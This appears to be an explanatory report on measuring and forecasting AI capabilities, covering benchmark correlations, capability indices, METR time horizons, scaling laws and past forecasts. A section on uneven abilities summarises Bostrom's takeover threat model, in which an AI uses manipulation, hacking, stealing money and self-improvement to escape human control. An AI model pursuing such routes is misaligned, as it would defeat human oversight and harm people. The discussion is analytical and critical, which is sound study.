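The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is more believable, but it might mean only that the later models were closer together in general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability with a variance of 9 and something specific to the test with a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. If the next group of models is half as spread out in general ability, the variance of that ability falls to 2.25 and the correlation to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. This fall is slightly larger than the one Krakauer observed, even though no model in the example has become more specialised.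 Tests that are nearly too easy have a similar effect, because the best models all score close to the maximum.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores of 19 models on five tests. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he reads this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. After each model's average is subtracted from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so if one is high, the others have to be lower. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation between the remainders has to be −0.25.

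Among the exceptions, competition maths and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks had one of 0.53. Models that were unusually good at one skill in a pair, given their general level, tended to be unusually good at the other. Even so, Krakauer found no second factor that passed a test against randomly shuffled scores.

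### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the general factor. Epoch AI uses it to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale. It can't simply average the scores, because few models have taken the same tests and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. Instead it uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the people taking them at the same time. A simple version is

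expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have taken none in common. Suppose a is 1 and an old model gets 50% on an easy benchmark. A middling model gets 90% on that benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and a new model gets 90% on the hard one. A score of 90% puts a model ln 9, or about 2.2 points, above a benchmark's difficulty. The middling model is therefore 2.2 points above the old one, and the new model is another 2.2 points higher, for a total lead of 4.4 points over the old model. The formula also predicts that the old model would get about 10% on the hard benchmark.

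The index helps compare models released years apart and estimate a missing score on a benchmark like those it includes. It can't show that ability is general, because it assumes each model has a single overall level of capability. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, but the index is built from those same benchmarks, and its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

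Two models with the same index can also have very different strengths, though Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering. The ADeLe Team adds that the scale can shift when the models or benchmarks used to build it change. And a single scale is a poor way to compare models with people, because no single order of difficulty fits both. Most people find simple visual puzzles easier than graduate-level science questions, but the science questions have been easier for many models.

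### Matching a system to a task

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with demand levels", starts from what each task requires. Lexin Zhou and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2026. It works like this:

1. Experts define 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and write a scale for each that runs from no demand to very high demand.
2. A language model uses these scales to rate how much of each ability every test question requires.
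3. An AI system answers the questions, and the researchers work out from its successes and failures what level it can handle on each ability.
4. A statistical model compares these levels with the demands of a new question and predicts whether the system will get it right.

A system with extensive chemistry knowledge but weak planning skills should therefore do well on a question about molecular structure and badly on one about scheduling laboratory work, even if both kinds of question are new to it.

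The ADeLe Team tried this on 15 models. It measured accuracy as how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a random question that a model got right than to a random one that the same model got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The method scored 78–88% on new questions from tasks for which it already had the model's results, and 73–85% on tasks for which it had none. Average accuracy fell only from about 82% on the familiar tasks to 80% on the unfamiliar ones.

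That small drop suggests the 18 abilities capture something that carries over between tasks. But the tasks were existing benchmarks, including school and law exams, which resemble each other much more than they resemble running a café. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025. The measure also depends only on whether a method ranks questions in the right order, so a method could score well and still predict success rates that are far too high.

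The ratings also help explain why scores on so many benchmarks correlate. Tests with different names may require much the same abilities. For nine of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team found no overlap between the abilities the test was supposed to measure and those it did measure.

### Six profiles

In August 2026, a team including researchers at Cambridge used this approach to profile six systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* covers three of Google's Gemini models and three from OpenAI, most of them small and cheap versions. From their answers to 19,535 questions, the team estimated eight abilities on a scale where each extra point means about 2.7 times as much of the ability:

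| Ability | Average of the six systems |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 4.1 |
| Language | 4.0 |
| Combining information and controlling how it is used | 3.7 |
| Memory for events | 3.2 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 2.0 |
| Reasoning about how to use things to reach a goal | 1.2 |
| Keeping track of objects that are out of view | 0.3 |

All six profiles had a similar shape. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning, where it scored 4.3 and the next best system scored 2.4. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language, so a test of knowledge alone would have given little warning of the gap in planning.

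The differences between abilities are less certain than the differences between systems. The team wrote a separate scale for each ability and doesn't claim that a high demand on one is as hard to meet as a high demand on another. If the scale for tracking objects is stricter than the scale for knowledge, every system will look weak at tracking objects, which would explain part of the profile they share. The questions were also mostly text, and the systems had no tools or external memory, so an agent that has them might have a different profile.

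The team then asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for 18 kinds of work, from coding to building rapport, and calculated how well each system suited each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18. But the employees gave a lot of weight to the same few abilities, such as planning and knowledge, for nearly every kind of work. The 18 results therefore largely repeat the same calculation, and are weaker evidence that one system can be best at everything than they may seem. They also show only which system suits a job better, not how often it would succeed.

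### Predicting a test that strong models haven't taken

Developers often want to predict how a stronger model will do on a task from the results of weaker ones. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from a model's size, training data and training compute. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use benchmark scores instead of size. The method reduces a model's scores on many benchmarks to a few principal components, then fits an S-shaped curve relating those components to the model's score on a new task.

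Kearns objects that the first component mostly reflects model size. Principal components also include each test's random error, so they can fit the tests in the sample too closely and predict new ones badly. His alternative lets size influence several underlying abilities, which then influence the scores, and treats the error in each score separately.

His thesis compares the two methods by leaving out one of the 19 tests at a time. Each method estimates the models' abilities from the other 18 tests. It then learns how those abilities relate to scores on the missing test, using only the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicts the scores of the top 20%. This is a demanding test of whether abilities predict each other, because the method must extrapolate to models better than any it learned from. Kearns reports that his method predicted the missing scores more accurately.

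Such predictions can be uneven. Scores on two tests of remembering items from a list had a correlation of 0.93, but scores on a sports test and a logic puzzle about who is lying had a correlation of only 0.11. Model size explained 52% of the variation on the test it predicted best, which involves spotting humorous changes to names, and 12% on the puzzle about lying. All 19 tests are multiple-choice, and the models come from a public leaderboard, so a method that works here might still fail to predict how well a frontier agent does on work that takes several weeks.

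### From tests to paid work

Two benchmarks of paid work gave very different results in autumn 2025. OpenAI's GDPval contains tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert on just under half of the tasks, and GPT-5 did so on roughly 40%.

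The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on less than 2%.

Length could explain much of this difference. A GDPval task took an expert about seven hours on average, and a Remote Labor Index project took about 29. If a project were like four GDPval tasks, and GPT-5 had an independent 40% chance of doing each one well enough, it would finish about 2.6% of projects (0.4⁴). This calculation is rough because many of the projects are much shorter than the average and the two benchmarks apply different standards. Weak visual skills probably lowered the scores too, since many projects depend on video or three-dimensional design.

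These scores are a year old, and models have improved quickly since. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on about 71% of GDPval tasks. By the same rough calculation, its chance of completing four in a row would be about 25%, a tenfold increase, although the success rate on single tasks less than doubled.

Two benchmarks can be highly correlated even when models' success rates on them are very different. If three models score 40%, 50% and 60% on short tasks and 1%, 2% and 3% on whole projects, the correlation is a perfect 1. A firm could use the short-task scores to decide which model to try, but it would be badly wrong to expect that model to finish 60% of its projects.

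## Can the level that future systems reach be forecast?

An AI company can predict fairly accurately how well its next model will guess the next word of a text. It is harder to predict the model's score on a particular benchmark, and harder still to predict whether the model could run a café or settle a strike. Forecasts of AI progress often confuse these three kinds of prediction.

### What scaling laws predict

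As a language model reads, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its training loss is the average over a huge amount of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a simple rule to their losses, known as a scaling law:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

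N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives it a loss of about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Under this rule, more computing can't lower the loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable.

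Developers can use such rules across a very wide range. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. But a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means only that the model's uncertainty about the next token has dropped from the equivalent of about seven equally likely options to about six. Developers can't tell from that whether the model can now prove theorems.

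This number of options, e^loss, is called perplexity. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Base models haven't had the later training with verifiable rewards, so the measure would miss much of the recent improvement in maths and programming.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, models scored close to zero on some kinds of arithmetic until they reached a certain size, then improved quickly.

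A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each step right:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

When a task takes many steps, the share of attempts that succeed can stay near zero and then jump, even though accuracy on each step has been rising steadily. A researcher who tracked accuracy per step could have predicted the jump. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4, predicting its success rate on part of a programming test from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power.

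This explains many apparent jumps, but it doesn't make every ability predictable. A forecaster has to know the steps and be able to measure them, which is much easier for long multiplication than for calming an angry customer. Accuracy on a single step can also jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a threshold. And all-or-nothing scoring suits much real work, since a bank transfer fails if one digit is wrong.

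### Measuring tasks in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, proposed the 50% time horizon, a measure that covers both very weak and very strong models. A model's horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

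METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results, which can be written as

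chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β has to equal ¼, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

If GPT-5 ran the same risk of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. The real gap is wider because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate reaches 80% only when tasks are so short that it always fails at few of them. The gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.6, which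 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes.

Two statistical checks suggest that METR's growth rate is more reliable than its individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested.

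Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, so raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this easier range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the top of it by early 2025, so some of the growth between them was less impressive than it looked. The growth since then has been on longer tasks, where Fithian found that difficulty does rise steadily with length.

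### From 12 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, or 3.8 doublings. At 80% reliability, the same month is 7.2 doublings away. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and the forecast date depends heavily on which trend continues:

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 11 months, in January 2027 | 21 months |
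| 4 months (several later estimates) | 15 months, in May 2027 | 29 months |
| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to early 2025) | 27 months, in spring 2028 | 50 months |

The 89-day figure comes from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that models had nearly exhausted that set, and in May METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its success rate doesn't fall to 50% within the data, so METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond the tasks it has.

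Small differences in success rate then change the estimated horizon a lot. With a β of 0.6, roughly that of Opus 4.6, a model that succeeds at 60% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 31 hours, while one that succeeds at 70% has a horizon of about 66 hours. With only a handful of such tasks, one more success could account for the difference.

METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. Horizons rose from 12 hours with Opus 4.6 to 40 hours with Astra seven months later, or one doubling about every four months. The middle row of the table has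 therefore held up so far, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month in about April 2027.

### Beyond software

Horizons for other kinds of work are growing too, but from very different starting points. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but were growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, computer use trails software by about two years. Self-driving improved much more slowly, so its delay can't be estimated the same way.

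METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of thousands or more. METR's test tasks also have clear instructions, and a program scores the results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this makes the tasks unrealistic, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are too new to have a trend. Forecasters can extrapolate from seven years of programming results, but they have no comparable record for most work with people, policies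 and organisations, such as keeping a client's trust.

OpenAI has published results from its own researchers' daily work. The share of tasks that its agents completed on their own rose between March and the autumn, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
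|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results are far below what METR's benchmark would suggest. They varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates 80% horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons calculated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

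Part of that gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Progress looks better at lower levels of reliability. By the autumn, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had on tasks of 2 to 4 hours in March, so the length of task they could complete at least 23% of the time had roughly doubled or more. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

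In a simpler test, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

### A steady index and sudden tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, has risen fairly steadily. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to the recent trend in METR's data.

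Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working memory. Anyone forecasting the score would therefore have had to forecast the harness as well.

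On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the set between those dates, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 had been faulty and impossible to score on, the July 2025 score would have been about 9% on the sound problems, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

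A capability index can rise steadily while scores on individual benchmarks jump, because each benchmark's expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. If the index rises seven points in six months while a benchmark score goes from 0.5% to 62.7%, that benchmark's curve is steep enough that a rise from 10% to 90% would take only 5.3 points, or less than five months. On a much shallower curve, with a slope (a in Epoch AI's formula) of 0.1, the same rise would take about three years at the same pace.

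Nobody can tell how steeply benchmark scores will rise. A score near zero shows that a test is too hard for current models but reveals almost nothing about how much too hard it is. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* adds that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of much later systems anyway, because researchers haven't yet built tests that would challenge those systems.

The index may also be steady only because it leaves out unreleased models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may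 have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Naam instead attributes much of the public part of this trend to Anthropic catching up with its rivals, since a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier does. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

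### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They slightly overestimated how well models would recognise images subtly altered to fool them, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

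Steinhardt predicted in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) that a language model in 2030 would be superhuman at coding, hacking and maths, work about five times as fast as a person, and run as more than a million parallel copies that could pool what they learned. Progress in coding and maths is well ahead of his forecast. By 2026 models could speed up training code far more than a skilled person could in a day, and they had solved problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. His prediction about hacking is harder to judge, because although AI agents broke into several real organisations in 2026, the best human hackers might have managed the same. Models don't yet pool their learning as he predicted, because they still don't learn from ordinary use, but his prediction was for 2030.

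The Forecasting Research Institute's panels also expected slower progress in maths than occurred. In 2022 its superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6%. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a later study of biological risks, the Institute's typical expert thought AI wouldn't match a team of leading virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work until after 2030. Tests showed that a model had already done so in April 2025.

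*AI 2027* made the opposite error and predicted progress that was too fast. Its fast scenario required a score of 85% on the SWE-bench Verified software problems by the summer of 2025, when the best was about 75%. A chart of its forecast showed an 80% time horizon of about four hours by the end of that year. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes commenters who pointed out that GPT-5's was 25 minutes, including one who correctly doubted that any model would manage an eightfold increase within the year. But Naam's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than forecast.

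Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the superhuman programmer predicted for 23 months after the scenario's publication would arrive after about 35 months, in spring 2028. They thought most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast to later than 2027, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that after METR's report on Anthropic, he wrote that an "intelligence explosion" seemed likely in 2027 after all.

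That report also surprised more cautious forecasters. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, then AI sped up research there by about 1.7 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the estimate of Kokotajlo's group.

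The panels mostly underestimated the pace of progress, especially in maths, whereas *AI 2027* overestimated it for both software scores and reliability. These examples aren't a fair sample, because people remember surprising misses better than forecasts that came out right. A large error in a time-horizon forecast can be converted into a delay. Naam says the original *AI 2027* overestimates the length of tasks AI can do in real work by more than a hundredfold. That is about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. If real-work horizons grow much more slowly than benchmark ones, as Naam believes, the delay could be many times longer.

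### What happens beyond the best humans?

Most measures of AI become harder to use beyond the human range. METR measures the length of a task by timing people who finish it. It could still estimate the length of a project that would take years, but it couldn't pay enough people to check the estimate, and a project that no person could finish would have no length by this measure.

The time horizon may also start to grow faster than exponentially. People fail more often at longer tasks too, so an agent that was more reliable than people at every length would have no meaningful upper limit to its horizon. Reaching that point by a fixed date would require growth faster than any exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a faster curve of this kind. This is only weak evidence about growth near human reliability, because the models in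 that data were far from that level.

Epoch AI's index has no upper limit, but it needs tests that somebody can mark, and these are much scarcer in management than in maths. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that equal steps on a scale needn't be equal gains in ability. A straight line on a chart may therefore continue while the ability people care about speeds up or stalls.

Chess is the best example of a trend that passed through the human range. In the late 1960s the best program had a rating of about 1500. Deep Blue reached about 2850 in 1997, an average gain of roughly 45 points a year. The best engines are now at around 3700, so the average gain since then has been about 29 points a year. Extending the earlier trend from 1997 would have given a rating of about 4150 today, which is about 450 points too high but much closer than a prediction that progress would stop near the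 world champion's level. The best human performance wasn't a natural stopping point in chess, but in a task with little room for improvement beyond the human level, a steady trend would have to flatten soon after passing it.

Go shows how a forecast based on a steady trend can fail when a new method appears. In 2013 a leading program still needed a head start of four stones to beat a professional. Three years later AlphaGo, which combined older search methods with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, without a head start.

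## Can strong abilities make up for weak ones?

Even if we could perfectly forecast each ability, we wouldn't know how much an AI with uneven abilities could get done, because most work needs several abilities at once. Launching a product takes design, bargaining, bookkeeping and tact with staff. An AI that is superhuman at design but bad at bargaining might fail for that reason, or it might find a way to avoid bargaining.

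### Chains and detours

In the weakest-link model, a job is a series of steps and fails if any step fails. A system that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time finishes the job 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If it gets one step right only half the time, it finishes the job 46% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise that to only 50%, while improving the weak step from 50% to 75% would raise it to 69%.

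Slow steps also limit how fast a job can be done, just as unavoidable waiting limits the pace of research in biology. If AI does 80% of a job fifty times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job is only 4.6 times faster, or 1/(0.2 + 0.8/50).

In the substitution model, an AI can use a strong ability to buy, build or bypass one it lacks. For example, an AI that can't negotiate well but is good at making money could hire a human negotiator. One good at machine learning could train another model to negotiate. An AI running a shop could set fixed prices so that nobody needs to negotiate.

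A system can also make up for a weak step by retrying it. If it can tell when it has failed, five independent attempts raise a 50% chance of success to 97%, and the ten-step job then succeeds about 88% of the time. This works in programming, where a failed test can be rerun many times, but not in diplomacy when an insult to a president affects every later attempt.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom takes substitution much further. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises them:

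| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | stealing computers and money, or escaping |
| Technology research | creating weapons, surveillance or spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | earning money to pay for its plans |

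An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. The AI that out-argued debating champions fell far short of that standard.

An AI wouldn't need to start with all six. If it were good enough at AI research, it could identify an ability it lacked, design a way to train it, and test the result. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post on the same chapter, quotes Bostrom as saying that this puts all other intellectual abilities, including empathy and political skill, within the system's "indirect reach".

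This argument assumes that AI research doesn't depend on the missing abilities. Research is also a chain of steps, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at the engineering than at producing an answer the original authors would accept. A system like that might be very good at building a social skill that someone had specified but bad at working out which skill it needed.

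The argument also assumes that the system can get feedback on the new ability. Hua and colleagues' small negotiation model is an example of building a missing skill, but they could score each practice negotiation quickly. Suppose an ability takes 20 rounds of trial and correction to develop. If each round takes an hour, the system needs less than a day. If it has to wait a year to see whether a client still trusts it, 20 rounds take 20 years, and running thousands of trials at once doesn't shorten the wait. A realistic simulation of clients would avoid the wait, but the system would need to know a lot about people to build one.

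Bostrom expects a large gain in intelligence to bring a large gain in power, since humans became far more powerful than other animals with only slightly broader mental abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't control the world.

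One reply to Davis's objection is that human power comes largely from passing on knowledge, which elephants can't do nearly as well. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but very little of our technology. This makes the objection weaker against AI models, which start with a large share of what people have written down. It also suggests that raw intelligence isn't enough without tools and accumulated knowledge.

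Hiring people to make up for weak abilities has limits too. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* imagines an AI that can only trade shares but does it so well that it gains much of the world's wealth, which it could use to hire people. Another replies that people would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. An AI could hire one negotiator without anyone objecting, but people would have more reason to stop it as it tried to buy more power.

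### An assistant with amnesia

In today's models, strong abilities already hide weak ones. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and gives two main examples. Developers make up for the lack of lasting memory by putting huge amounts of text into a model's context, which is everything it can take into account at once, and for unreliable recall by letting the model search for facts.

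Both workarounds are useful, and for short jobs the user may never notice the weakness. A model that can read an entire codebase before each task doesn't need to remember it from yesterday. The workarounds are less effective when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

An AI office assistant that receives 50,000 tokens of messages and documents a day would fill a million-token context in 20 working days, and would then have to discard or compress something. A larger context would postpone the problem but require more and more computation as it filled. If the assistant reread its whole history once a day for a 250-day year, it would read about 125 times as much as if it read everything once. Developers can avoid some of that computation by storing intermediate results, but the model may still overlook the one message that matters.

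Written notes take up less room, but the assistant has to check them at the right time. Luna, the AI shop manager, overlooked months of lateness even though its attendance policy was in its notes. A human manager would usually remember that she had a policy.

Search has a similar limit because it can only find what somebody has recorded. A salesperson can use it to look up a client's address and last five orders, but not to learn that she says "interesting" when she means no, unless a colleague has written that down. People learn this by working with someone, and *A Definition of AGI* argues that search can't replace this kind of learning. One remedy it suggests is a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

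The paper also compares an artificial mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. A system could score 90% on the paper's test but zero on storing memories, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. That would hardly matter if it were translating unrelated documents, but it would be a serious handicap if it were working as a family doctor.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, applies his bridge-on-pylons analogy to choosing AI for a workplace. A system does worse at work than on a benchmark when the workplace relies most on the tasks the system handles worst. For example, a model might get 95% of letter drafts right but only 60% of questions about a client's history. On a benchmark made up of 90% drafting and 10% client-history questions, it would score 91.5%. At a firm where the work was 30% drafting and 70% client-history questions,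 it would get only 70.5% right. Gans recommends that firms study their own mix of tasks before they commit to a system, and that developers publish results for each kind of task.

### Seventeen times the code

Software provides the best evidence on what happens when AI greatly speeds up one part of a job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

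They estimate the combined effect of three generations of tools. The earliest suggest code as a developer types, later ones edit files under her supervision, and the newest complete whole tasks on their own.

| What the researchers counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
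| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, fit the pieces together and decide when the product is ready.

Their model treats each stage as a combination of what the previous stage produced and the effort people put in. If AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

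[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how heavily the stage depends on the earlier one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. At σ = 0, the scarcer input sets the limit, as in the weakest-link model. When σ is above 1, a large amount of one input can largely replace the other.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the most that even unlimited code could add. If σ were 2, ten times as much code would more than quadruple output, and output would have no upper limit as code increased.

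The estimate covers developers and tools up to early 2026, so it could change. An AI that reviewed code as well as people do would remove one bottleneck. In the model, an improvement near the final stage increases output more than an equal one at the start, because its effect passes through fewer stages. AI that makes reviewing twice as fast might therefore lead to more finished software than AI that makes typing ten times as fast.

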